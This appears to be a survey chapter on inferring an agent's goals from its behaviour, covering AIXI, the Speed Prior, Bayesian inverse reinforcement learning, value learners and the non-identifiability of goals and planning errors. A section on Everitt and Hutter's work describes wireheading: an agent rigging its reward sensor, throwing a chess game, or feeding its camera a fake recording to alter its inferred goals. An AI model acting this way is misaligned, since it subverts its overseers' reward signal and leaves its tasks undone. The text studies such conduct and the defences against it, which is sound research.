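AIXI is a planner that takes in a utility function and a prior, which represents its beliefs, and outputs a policy. An observer who sees the policy might try to infer which utility function produced it. *Inferring human values for safe AGI design* (2015) was an early proposal for a general framework for estimating a person's values from behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (2018) explicitly "inverts" the reinforcement learning framework. It takes the environment as given and works out how an agent with each possible utility function would act, allowing for some random exploration. It then calculates how probable the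 observed actions are under each utility function.

The calculation is much harder to interpret if the observer does not know what the agent believes. Suppose the one-cycle coffee drinker chooses espresso over an instant coffee worth 0.5. It may think the machine works with probability 0.6 and value a working espresso at 1. Or it may think the probability is 0.2 and value the espresso at 3. Probability times value is 0.6 in both cases, and only this product affects the choice.

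The same exchange works for longer lives. Let ξ(h) be the probability that an agent's prior gives to the observations in a history h, given the actions in it, and let ξ′ be any other prior that gives every history some probability. Define a new utility function by

U′(h) = U(h) ξ(h) / ξ′(h).

When an agent with prior ξ′ and utility U′ computes expected utility, it multiplies the two and ξ′ cancels, so for any finite lifetime every policy has exactly the same expected utility as it had for the original agent. Even an observer who knew how the agent ranked every possible policy, including those it would never follow, could therefore not tell which pair of beliefs and goals it had.

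In the corridor, an odd belief can produce the same behaviour as an odd goal, even when the agent makes no mistakes. One perfect agent knows exactly how the corridor works and likes rooms 2 and 3 almost as much as the coffee, which makes RRLR its best policy. Another perfect agent wants only coffee, but its prior gives nearly all the weight to a program in which walking from room 3 into room 4 shuts down the coffee machine for good, and an attendant occasionally brings a cup to anyone in room 2 or 3. This agent also goes right in rooms 1 and 2, turns back in room 3, and goes right in room 4 if it starts there. Because it paces between rooms 2 and 3, it never tests its belief about the machine. Each round without an attendant lowers its estimate of the chance that one will come, but the estimate never reaches zero, and the agent expects to gain nothing by going on to room 4. Telling this agent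 that the machine is safe would get it to the coffee, but would not change what the first agent does, because the first agent already knows.

Leike and Hutter proved a general version of this. If an agent has a finite lifetime, then for any policy there is a universal prior under which an AIXI that maximises ordinary reward must follow that policy. An observer who allows every such prior can therefore attribute the same goal to any behaviour.

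Requiring the agent's beliefs to change sensibly over time does not remove the ambiguity. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) study descriptions that combine an environment the agent supposedly believes in with a goal it is supposedly trying to reach. Every system fits at least one such description, if only a trivial one, and usually many. They prove that if a description fits an agent without limits on its memory or reasoning, a version updated by Bayes' rule still fits after the next observation. The update also assumes that the agent has not yet reached its goal, whether or not it has. An observer could therefore use a wrong description indefinitely without finding an inconsistency.

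As McGregor and colleagues point out, inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by treating the environment as known and only the goal as unknown. Amin and Singh's experimenter, who rearranges the environment to reveal an agent's preferences, relies on the same assumption, because the agent has to know how each new environment works. Without this assumption, the observer has to compare pairs of beliefs and goals, and could favour pairs with shorter descriptions. The formula for U′ contains both priors, so U′ will often take longer to describe than the original utility function. The corridor example is less clear-cut, because the observer would have to compare the length of a description of a fragile coffee machine and an attendant with the length of a list of how much the agent likes each room.

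## The Speed Prior and the cost of running time

Neither M nor AIXI accounts for how long a program runs. In Serious Science's lecture *Speed Prior*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber objects that M therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He argues that this does not fit the ordinary idea of simplicity. As a comparison, he points to the files on a personal computer, most of which took microseconds to compute, while a few took hours and very few took days.

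Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) postulates that the total prior probability of everything the most efficient method cannot compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. Data that need more than a million steps would then have a combined probability of about one in a million, and data that need more than two million would have half that.

### Running every program at once

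The postulate depends on which way of computing everything is most efficient. A computer cannot run all programs one after another, because the first one that never stops would keep the rest from running, but it can divide its time among them. A simple method gives the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on. Programs far down the list run very slowly. More than a million programs are shorter than 20 bits, so a 20-bit program gets less than one step in every 2^1,000,000.

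Schmidhuber's algorithm FAST works in phases instead. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, restarting each program from the beginning. In phase 5, for example, a 2-bit program gets 8 steps, a 3-bit program gets 4, and a 5-bit program gets 1. In phase 6, these numbers double, and 6-bit programs get their first step. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before it, so repeating the earlier work only about doubles the total running time.

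FAST prints every computable string as quickly as the fastest program for that string, to within a constant factor. For a 20-bit program, the factor is about two million, regardless of the output's length.

A program that takes t steps to print x first does so in the phase whose number is |p| + log₂ t, rounded up. The lowest value of this sum over all programs for x is the string's *Kt complexity*:

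Kt(x) = min over p of (|p| + log₂ t(p, x)).

In Kt, one extra bit of program length counts as much as a doubling of the running time. If a 30-bit loop prints a million alternating Rs and Ls in four million steps, the Kt of that sequence is at most about 52. For a million coin tosses, Kt is almost certainly around a million, as K is.

Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once a search has found a program for x whose length plus the logarithm of its running time is 52, it only has to check programs with a lower total, and each of those either prints x within a known number of steps or can be ruled out. Leonid Levin showed in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984) that an algorithm can list all strings with a Kt of n in time exponential in n. He also pointed out that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt solves any search problem as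 fast as possible, up to a constant factor.

That constant can be enormous, but prior knowledge reduces it. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) calculates that a search of this kind takes 2^ℓ × T steps to find a solution with an ℓ-bit description that runs for T steps. If learning from earlier problems shortens the description by ten bits, the search becomes about a thousand times faster.

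### Turning phases into probabilities

The original Speed Prior gives each phase of FAST half the weight of the one before:

S_Fast(x) = Σ_i 2^−i Σ_p 2^−|p|,

where the inner sum covers the programs that print a string beginning with x in phase i. This satisfies the postulate. A string that has not appeared by the end of phase k gets weight only from later phases, whose combined weight is at most 2^−k, and FAST needs about 2^(k+1) steps to get that far.

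The same prior also describes the output of a coin-tossing procedure that Schmidhuber calls GUESS:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, set a time limit of 2^i steps.
2. Run the reference machine. Whenever it asks for another bit of its program, toss the coin to choose the bit, and halve the time limit.
3. Stop when the number of steps taken exceeds the limit.

S_Fast(x) is the probability that the output of GUESS begins with x. A program p of |p| bits gets at most 2^(i−|p|) steps, as in phase i of FAST. GUESS nearly always stops quickly, but its expected running time is infinite. Each doubling of the time limit is half as likely, so every possible limit adds the same amount to the average.

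Schmidhuber had already used an almost identical procedure to search for the weights of small artificial neural networks. On several toy problems, the networks it found from a few training examples did extremely well on new examples. To predict how data x continues, he recommended choosing the continuation y that gives the whole string xy the lowest Kt.

An observer who uses this prior has little reason to keep looking for a better explanation. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) considers whether more searching would further compress data that have already been compressed. If the data come from the Speed Prior, the probability of further progress is approximately zero, because any shorter program that a long search has missed must be slow.

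### Counting length once or twice

Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant that subtracts the running time more directly. Each program's weight under M is simply divided by the number of steps it takes:

S_Kt(x) = Σ_p 2^−|p| / t(p, x).

Dividing by the running time also satisfies the postulate in its later form, "at most inversely proportional". If every program for a string takes more than t steps, the division reduces the string's weight to less than 1/t of its weight under M. The weights under M of non-overlapping strings add up to at most one, so the total weight of any non-overlapping set of these slow strings is less than 1/t.

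Filan and colleagues also found that, up to a constant factor, the original prior is

S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ_p 2^−2|p| / t(p, x).

The exponent contains the program's length twice because, in GUESS, each extra bit halves the program's probability twice. A coin toss has to produce the correct bit, and the bit also halves the time limit, so the initial run of tosses has to be one toss longer.

Suppose two programs print the person's record in the corridor. Program A is 20 bits long and takes 4,096 (2^12) steps, perhaps because it works out each turn afresh. Program B is 25 bits long and takes 32 (2^5) steps, because it stores more of the answer.

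| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^−20 | 2^−25 | A ahead by 32 to 1 |
| S_Kt | 2^−32 | 2^−30 | B ahead by 4 to 1 |
| S_Fast, up to a constant | 2^−52 | 2^−55 | A ahead by 8 to 1 |

FAST finds B in phase 30 and A in phase 32, yet S_Fast gives A more weight. B's two-phase lead raises its weight relative to A's by a factor of four, but its five extra bits lower it by a factor of 32. So despite its name, S_Fast can favour a short, slow program over a longer one that prints the same data sooner.

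With both speed priors, slow programs lose their influence as the data grow. Suppose a program p prints the first n symbols of a sequence in f(n) steps, and consider all the programs that need more than g(n) steps, where g grows faster than f. Under S_Kt, the slow programs have a combined weight of at most 1/g(n), while p has a weight of 2^−|p|/f(n). The ratio of the slow programs' weight to p's is therefore at most 2^|p| f(n)/g(n), which shrinks to zero as n grows.

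As a result, the relative weight of two explanations can change even though both fit the behaviour equally well. Under M, the 38-bit pacing program always outweighs the 40-bit coffee program by four to one. Suppose the coffee program needs n steps to print n symbols, while the pacing program restarts its simulation before each symbol and needs n² steps. After a million symbols, the coffee program outweighs the pacing program by 250,000 to one under S_Kt. This change comes from running time alone, and the same thing could happen if an observer applied Kt to planner-reward pairs.

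Running time also depends more heavily on the reference machine than length does. A translator between two universal machines adds a fixed number of bits to every program, but it may raise running times to some power. If another machine squared the running times of A and B without changing their lengths, S_Fast would weight B 16 times as heavily as A.

### How well speed priors predict

Filan and colleagues proved the first general bounds on how well a speed prior predicts. They measured performance by *loss*, a penalty between 0 and 1 for each prediction, such as 1 for every wrong guess. They compared the speed prior's loss with that of an informed predictor, which knows the true source μ.

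The bound for S_Kt covers sources that are *estimable in polynomial time*. This means that a program can calculate the probability μ gives to any string of n symbols, to within a constant factor, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Someone who turns left in room 3 nine times in ten is such a source. If L_n is the informed predictor's expected loss over n predictions, the extra loss from using S_Kt is at most

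2D_n + 2√(L_n D_n),

where D_n grows in proportion to log n. Since L_n cannot exceed n, the extra loss is O(√(n log n)), meaning that it is at most a constant times √(n log n). The average extra loss per prediction therefore shrinks to zero. With a constant of 1, a million predictions would cost about 4,000 more errors than the informed predictor makes, though the real constant depends on the source.

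The proof uses dominance, as Solomonoff's does. Filan and colleagues construct a decoder that assigns each string an interval between 0 and 1 as wide as the string's probability under μ. The decoder reads coin flips as the binary digits of a number and prints the string whose interval contains that number. A string with a probability of one in a thousand needs about 10 to 12 flips. Because μ is quick to estimate, the decoder is quick to run, so the penalty for its running time divides the string's weight by at most a power of n. The ratio μ(x)/S_Kt(x) is therefore also at most a power of n, and its logarithm is at most a multiple of log n. For M, the corresponding logarithm stays below a constant, so M's total error is finite, while the total error of S_Kt may keep growing.

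When a deterministic program produces the sequence in polynomial time, the informed predictor makes no errors, so L_n is zero and S_Kt makes only O(log n) errors. S_Fast has the same guarantee, because a program p that prints the data in t steps gives the data a weight of at least 2^−2|p|/t, and the total shortfall of the predictions from certainty is at most the negative natural logarithm of that weight.

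If the 12-bit loop that prints the person's pacing needs ten million machine steps for a million symbols, the total shortfall is at most 8.3 for M, 24.4 for S_Kt and 32.8 for S_Fast. Making the record ten times longer raises the bounds for S_Kt and S_Fast by 2.3 each and leaves the bound for M unchanged.

For sources that involve chance, nobody has proved a useful bound for S_Fast. Counting length twice also charges twice for the coin flips that the decoder reads, so the proof gives only

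S_Fast(x) ≥ μ(x)² / (a power of n).

The resulting bound on the total error includes the entropy of the source, a measure of its randomness. Each time the person who turns left nine times in ten visits room 3, the entropy increases by about 0.47 bits, so the bound grows in proportion to the length of the record and guarantees nothing.

Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast fails here, and no later work appears to have settled the question. A rough calculation supports their suspicion. If S_Fast effectively squares the source's probabilities, it turns odds of 9 to 1 on a left turn into 81 to 1. It would still predict the more likely turn, but anyone who bet at its odds would lose money.

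In *The New AI* (2003), Schmidhuber also proposed AIS, an agent that follows AIXI's rule but uses the Speed Prior, S_Fast, in place of M. Its predictions of the consequences of its actions converge to the true probabilities if S_Fast dominates the true source, but S_Fast dominates far fewer sources than M does.

### What the predictions cost

Both speed priors are computable to any desired accuracy, unlike M. An algorithm can run FAST phase by phase, add up the weights of the programs that have printed x, and stop when the remaining phases can't change the total by more than the allowed error.

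For S_Fast, the remainder after k phases is at most 2^−k. The prior gives any binary string of length n a weight of at least about 2^−2n, because some program contains the string and prints it. So roughly 2n phases are enough, and the computing time is exponential in n.

S_Kt is harder to compute because it gives more weight to long programs. There are 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits, and each might print x in the k + 1 steps needed to read the program. So the programs that FAST has not reached could together still contribute 1/(k + 1), which shrinks very slowly as k grows. Filan and colleagues therefore need about 2^n phases, which makes the computation time doubly exponential. For a string of 20 symbols, ignoring smaller factors, their method takes about a trillion steps for S_Fast and 2^1,000,000 for S_Kt.

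Faster methods may exist, but none can run in polynomial time. The proof adds a time limit to Putnam's argument. If a method did run in polynomial time, another polynomial-time program could use it to print a sequence on which the prior makes an error at every step, but the prior should make only a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence printed by a polynomial-time program. This rules out accurate approximation in polynomial time as well as exact calculation.

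The argument does not carry over to Kt itself. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls it a longstanding open problem to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm computes Kt.

The calculation takes less time when a program can print the sequence in polynomial time. FAST soon reaches that program, and S_Fast can be approximated in polynomial time and S_Kt in exponential time. To predict the next symbol, the algorithm also has to find the weight of the less likely continuation. A program for that continuation can run the original program for n symbols and then print the other symbol, which adds only the few bits needed to specify n.

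Even then, a polynomial running time can include a huge constant factor. The time for S_Fast includes a factor of 2^(2|p|), where |p| is the length in bits of the program that produces the data. If the person chose each turn using a good cipher with a 128-bit secret key, a program containing the key would be short and fast, but the factor would be at least 2^256.

Cryptography gives a reason to expect this difficulty with any time-limited universal predictor. A *one-way function* is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) explains that, roughly speaking, the probabilities of time-bounded universal priors can be calculated efficiently only if one-way functions do not exist. Its method avoids the calculation by drawing approximate samples from such a prior. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*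 (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the conditions under which efficient estimates of time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity would make prediction efficient.

Another way to save time is to give up some generality. Vladimir Vovk proved in 1989 that a polynomial-time predictor can learn every source within a chosen limit on running time and description length. But the user has to fix the limit in advance, and the predictor may fail on a source that exceeds it. S_Kt needs no such limit, but it takes far longer to compute.

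### The Speed Prior in physics

Schmidhuber devised the Speed Prior as a theory about the universe. He assumes that a deterministic program computes all of history, and that whatever runs it has limited time and would sensibly use FAST. The universe would then be a sample from S_Fast.

Schmidhuber draws several predictions from the Speed Prior. In the post *Where does all the randomness come from?*, he argues that each new bit of a truly random history at least doubles the time needed to compute it, so the prior gives such histories very little weight. Events that look random, such as the moment a neutron decays, should therefore come from a short and fast pseudorandom generator that physicists could discover. The probability that the universe will last 2^n times longer than it already has should be at most about 2^−n. *The New AI* adds that large-scale quantum computing will not work well,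 because simulating it would take too many resources.

These conclusions depend on what sort of computer is running the universe. In a mailing-list exchange with Schmidhuber (2000), a correspondent imagined a machine that duplicates itself whenever it reads a new bit and so tries both values at once. Random histories would take little time to compute on this machine, and a speed prior based on it would satisfy the postulate without implying that randomness is only apparent. Schmidhuber replied that endless duplication leads to uncountable sets, which he rejects because there is no evidence that explaining the world requires them. This preference is defensible, but it is an assumption about physics that is not part of the postulate.

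The predictions are also hard to test. Schmidhuber concedes that the one about the universe's duration is unverifiable, and that failing to find the pseudorandom generator by any given date would not refute its existence. The prediction about quantum computers is easier to test. *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) reports experiments on quantum processors in a regime that is hard for ordinary computers to simulate. These results count somewhat against the prediction, although it concerns much larger machines. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) proposes using quantum computers to calculate a finite version of the Speed Prior.

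## The view that Bayes' rule and a simplicity prior can recover an agent's goals

The shortest programs that output the person's record in the corridor include no goals, so an observer who wants to infer goals has to build them into the hypotheses. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a justification for doing so in *True Believers* (1981), where he argued that if we can reliably predict much of a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, it really does have beliefs and desires.

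Dennett calls this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. The observer first assumes that the thing is perfectly rational, works out what it ought to believe given what it has been exposed to and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. The observer then lowers the standard of rationality as the evidence requires. Other methods work for simpler things. A cook who expects a forgotten pot to burn relies on physics, and someone who sets an alarm clock relies on its design, without needing to know whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

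The intentional stance lets an observer predict a lot from very little information. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman on the phone tells someone to pick up a bottle of wine on the way home, since the boss is coming to dinner within the hour. Anyone overhearing her can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian physicist could make the same prediction by tracking particles, but would need an enormous number of facts about the journey. The Martian would also miss that many other journeys would have ended the same way. Dennett therefore considers the pattern objective, although an observer can see it only by attributing goals.

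One objection to the intentional stance is that it fits everything. A lectern, for example, behaves as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett answers that attributing this belief and desire to the lectern predicts nothing new, because we already knew it would stay put and chose them to match.

By this test, neither goal, coffee or pacing, is worth attributing to the person as long as they stay in the corridor, because RRLR already predicts every step. Dennett accepts that two interpretations can be about equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. But he expects this to matter very little for people, because they act in many different settings. The workings of a simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank. If the thermostat could also recognise shivering occupants, buy fuel and check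 the weather stripping, it would be hard to find another job that its workings would suit.

### From the stance to a formula

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, turned Dennett's stance into a calculation. For a utility function u and a physical object, which Oesterheld calls a structure, Bayes' rule gives

P(u | structure) ∝ P(structure | u) × P(u).

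The first factor on the right, P(structure | u), needs interpretation because a goal does not produce an object the way a biased coin produces a string of tosses. Oesterheld treats "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "someone who wanted to maximise u chose this structure". The likelihood is then the probability that an approximately rational chooser with goal u would pick this structure over all the others that could have occupied the same place. This equivalence has odd results for tools. For example, a hot-water bottle would count as having the goal of a warm bed, because people choose one for that purpose.

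For any given goal, the likelihoods of all possible structures must add up to one, so a goal that many structures serve equally well gives each of them a low likelihood. Oesterheld's example is entropy, a measure of disorder. Almost everything increases entropy, so we do not usually conclude that an object wants to increase it. In the corridor, a chooser who wanted the person to reach the coffee would pick the policy RRRR. A chooser who only wanted the person to stay away from the coffee would be indifferent among the eight policies that go left in room 4, and would pick each with a probability of one in eight.

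The prior P(u) lowers the probability of goals like the lectern's. For any object, one can invent a utility function that its behaviour satisfies perfectly, and such a function will have a high likelihood. Oesterheld suggests using Solomonoff's prior for P(u), which makes a goal less probable the more detail it needs to spell out the object's behaviour. This works best when the behaviour is long and varied. A list of what to do in four rooms takes only four bits, so the penalty is small.

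### A world without labelled agents

Oesterheld wanted to state preference utilitarianism precisely. This moral theory holds that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Economists who formalise it usually start from a list of people and their utility functions, but a physical description of the world does not include such a list. Oesterheld therefore works with *cellular automata*, toy worlds made of cells that each hold one of a few values and change at every tick according to a fixed rule. The best known is Conway's Game of Life. A structure is any finite set of cells with particular values, and a utility function scores the entire history of the world.

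The formula also depends on when the structure exists. Otherwise, two identical patterns at different times would have the same utility function, and neither could care about its own fate without caring equally about the other's.

The welfare of a structure in a history h is the average of all utility functions, weighted by their posteriors:

U(structure) = Σ_u P(u | structure) u(h).

Oesterheld compares two histories by adding up the welfare of every structure at every moment in each. The total depends on how one scales the utility functions, because doubling someone's utility function doubles their weight in the sum without changing their preferences. Oesterheld acknowledges this problem and sets it aside.

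The sum includes pebbles and empty space as well as people, and the posteriors for a pebble's possible utility functions must add up to one. Oesterheld therefore lets objects without goals have constant utility functions, which give every history the same score. A pebble would plausibly end up with one. A chooser who does not care what happens is no more likely to pick a pebble than anything else, but few goals would make a pebble much more likely, and a constant function has a very short description. Oesterheld also considers letting an object have several goals or none, as a patient can have several diseases or none, but chooses to make goals mutually exclusive.

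In ordinary Bayesian inference, the posterior describes uncertainty about a hidden fact. Oesterheld says there is no such fact here, because only the structure exists and we just imagine that it has a true utility function. On this view, a posterior of 70 per cent for coffee would mean that coffee makes up 70 per cent of what counts as good for the person, and further investigation could not reveal that they had wanted to pace all along.

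### A posterior for the person in the corridor

Oesterheld does not specify the likelihood, but there is a widely used candidate for agents in a known environment. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent is *noisily rational*, meaning that it can make mistakes but is less likely to make costly ones. The probability of action a in state s is

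P(a | s, R) = e^(αQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(αQ(s, b)),

where Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum covers all available actions b. The number α expresses the observer's confidence in the agent's competence. An agent with an α of zero acts at random, and one with a very high α almost never makes a mistake. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed actions gives the likelihood of the reward function R.

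The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the coffee-seeker gets a reward of 1 for each moment in room 5, the pacer gets 1 for each moment in room 2 or 3, and the avoider gets −1 for each moment in room 5. Their goals take 5, 7 and 6 bits to describe, respectively, α is 2, and the discount factor is still 0.9. The observer sees the person act once in each of the first four rooms.

| Goal | Prior | Right in room 1 | Right in room 2 | Left in room 3 | Right in room 4 | Likelihood | Posterior |
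|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 57% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.032 | 70% |
| Pace | 14% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.020 | 11% |
| Avoid coffee | 29% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.018 | 19% |

Each goal implies that the person made one mistake, in room 3 for the coffee-seeker and in room 4 for the other two. The avoider's mistake is the least serious, because someone who enters the coffee room can leave at once. But the avoider has no reason to prefer either direction in the first three rooms, so a goal of avoiding coffee explains little of what the person did there.

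Bayes' rule with a simplicity prior gives a definite and fairly sensible answer, but small changes to the assumptions can overturn it. If α is 5, mistakes that lose a lot of reward become so improbable that avoiding coffee becomes the most probable goal, at 59 per cent. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling α, so the scale of the rewards matters, although it made no difference for a perfectly rational agent. The simpler likelihood in *Agents and Devices* depends only on how often the agent took a best action. Coffee and pacing would then tie, with three best actions out of four each, and only the prior would separate them.

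The table also leaves out a person who wants nothing, whose utility function is constant. This person would go left or right at random and produce these four actions with probability 1/16 (0.0625), which is higher than any likelihood in the table. With the same prior weight as the coffee-seeker, this person would get a posterior of 58 per cent, so four actions that include a mistake are weak evidence of any goal.

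More observations do not necessarily help. Suppose the observer watches the person go from room 2 to room 3 and back two more times. The posterior probability of pacing rises to 82 per cent and that of coffee falls to 2 per cent, although RRLR already predicted these moves. This happens because the likelihood treats every left turn in room 3 as a separate slip, and a coffee-seeker would be very unlikely to slip so often. Ramachandran and Amir justify multiplying the probabilities by assuming that the agent's policy stays the same over time. But if the policy contains a mistake, the agent will repeat it on every visit, so the repetitions are not independent evidence. To allow for this, the observer would have to include planners with fixed faults among the hypotheses, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity cannot then separate the faults from the goals.

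The method does well when mistakes are mild. Ramachandran and Amir tested it in randomly generated environments with 10 to 1,000 states. Some of their simulated agents had not quite finished learning the best policy, and others looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered the agents' rewards much more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. But these agents were close to optimal, and none had anything like a permanent wrong turn.

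An observer can also use evidence other than actions. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure, so an observer can infer some of a person's values from others. For instance, knowing that the person wants to stay awake for a night shift would make coffee a more probable goal, even if the observer saw no further steps in the corridor. A prior based only on the length of each goal's description would miss this connection.

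### Agents that act on the posterior

A helper who must act immediately can average over the person's possible goals. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is optimal for the average reward function. With the posteriors in the table, the average reward is 0.11 for each of rooms 2 and 3 and about 0.5 for the coffee room, so the helper should lead the person to the coffee.

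A helper with more time could find out more first. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that takes this into account, called a *value learner*. It chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_h P(h | past, a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h),

where h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes. The first probability is the agent's forecast of how things will go. The second is the posterior it would give each utility function after seeing that history. The post *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that delivers a sandwich and does not know whether the customer is at home or at work. When it learns the customer's location, it also learns which delivery has value.

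Suppose the helper in the corridor can either lead the person to the coffee or leave them pacing. A coffee-seeker values these outcomes at 1 and 0, a pacer at 0 and 1, and an avoider at −1 and 0. Leading the person to the coffee straight away has an expected utility of 0.70 − 0.19, or about 0.5. If the helper can ask first and get an honest answer, the expected utility is 0.70 + 0.11, or about 0.8. A value learner would therefore ask, just as a longer-lived AIXI tries the espresso machine.

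The drawback of Dewey's rule is that the agent scores each future by the beliefs it would hold in that future, so it can gain by influencing those beliefs. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this in an agent that learns from rewards. The term *wireheading* refers to an agent that tampers with its reward signal instead of doing its task. In their scheme, a human judge has a true utility function u and gives a reward according to the state s of the world. The agent observes a reward r and updates its beliefs by

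C(u | s, r) ∝ C(u) C(r | s, u),

where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u assigns the value r to s, and 0 otherwise, so updating discards hypotheses as it does in Solomonoff induction.

In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a chess program assigns probability ⅔ to its judge valuing a loss by the program at −1, and ⅓ to the judge valuing it at 1. In both cases the judge values a neutral position at 0. If the program lost on purpose and rigged its sensor to show a reward of 1, it would conclude with certainty that the judge likes it to lose. It would then count the loss as a complete success, although the expected value of losing under its original beliefs is −⅓. Everitt and Hutter prove that a value learner without further constraints rates every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does, so learning about the judge's values gives no protection against wireheading.

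Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to permit only actions for which two predictions of the program's reward agree. The program can make one prediction from its model of the world, which includes the sensor, and the other from its beliefs about the judge. The two agree when the sensor works properly. When the sensor is rigged, the model of the world predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but the beliefs about the judge give that reward a probability of only ⅓. Everitt and Hutter adapted the underlying principle from Armstrong (2015), *Motivated Value Selection*, which also studies agents with an incentive to manipulate what they learn.

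Under this constraint, the agent cannot expect any action to shift its beliefs in a particular direction, but it can still learn from the result. For example, deciding to look in the fridge doesn't make it more likely that there is milk, but seeing milk does. The chess program now values a deliberate loss at −⅓ and prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with ten possible utility functions, in which agents could choose how their sensor worked. The reward-maximiser always chose a sensor stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent was permitted only states with an accurate sensor. Both the proof and the simulation cover only a single action followed by a single reward, so they do not show how such an agent would behave over a lifetime.

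The same scheme covers inverse reinforcement learning if the person's actions replace the rewards and the noisily rational formula serves as the likelihood. The same risk remains, because a robot helper in the corridor could show its own camera a recording of someone pacing, conclude that the person wants to pace, and have nothing left to do.

### What the formula still lacks

Everitt and Hutter leave the prior over utility functions to the designer. They ask whether an agent's priors could satisfy their constraint if it used two like Solomonoff's, one for the world and one for utility functions, but they do not settle the question.

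Oesterheld's formula uses such a prior, which makes it incomputable. It also sums over every structure and every possible utility function, so nobody could apply it directly even to a simulated cellular automaton. Using it in the real world would require knowing the state of every particle and translating the definitions into physics.

The likelihood raises a different problem, because it depends on what a rational chooser would do, and philosophers disagree about that. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers a choice between a closed box alone and the closed box plus a thousand dollars. The predictor has already put a million dollars in the box if it foresaw that the chooser would leave the thousand behind. According to *evidential decision theory*, someone who wants money should take only the box, because that choice is a sign that the box is full. According to *causal decision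 theory*, they should take both, because the choice can no longer affect what is in the box. An observer who sees someone leave the thousand dollars would count this as evidence that the person wants money under the first theory and as evidence against it under the second. Oesterheld concludes that fully specifying the likelihood seems to require resolving this dispute.

Oesterheld's last concern is that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. The sum covers every finite pattern of cells at every moment, and only a tiny fraction of these patterns would resemble a person or an animal. If the posteriors of the rest put even a little weight on non-constant functions, their combined preferences could outweigh those of people and animals. Nobody can compute the sum, so this is hard to check. Oesterheld allows that further work may lead to revising or abandoning the formula.

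## The view that simplicity cannot separate goals from errors

The posterior for the person in the corridor relied on a fixed, noisily rational planner, which left only the reward function to infer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that if an observer does not know how a person turns goals into actions, the person's behaviour does not rule out any goal, and that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem.

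### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Further observation would therefore add nothing. A reward function gives every action in every state a score between −1 and 1. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if the planner p maps the reward function R to that policy, so that p(R) = π.

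Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Given a reward for coffee, for pacing or for standing in room 1, this planner outputs RRLR. Behaviour can therefore rule out combinations of planner and reward, such as a perfect planner with a reward for coffee alone, but it can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an informal version. According to the editor's note there, a machine could learn a person's biases and rewards together only with "more assumptions".

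Observing the person in new environments doesn't help either. Amin and Singh's experimenter could move the coffee and see what the person does, but that method assumes the person acts optimally. If the person's rationality is unknown, we can treat all the corridors as one large environment, in which each state specifies the corridor and the room. The theorem then applies to the person's policy for this large environment as before.

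Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They also express it in terms of probability. The likelihood of a policy given a reward function is a sum over planners,

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p),

and this sum has no value until the observer supplies a prior over planners, P(p).

Some researchers have inferred goals from faulty behaviour by allowing only a few planners. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, discusses a study in which simulated agents choose between doughnut shops, vegetarian cafés and noodle shops. The study considered six planners, some of which can abandon their long-term plans when they pass a doughnut shop. It recovered the planner and some of the preferences fairly well, but none of the six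 planners worked against its own goals. Even so, some of the study's conclusions left two explanations open, because an agent that chooses very randomly behaves much like one that barely cares where it eats.

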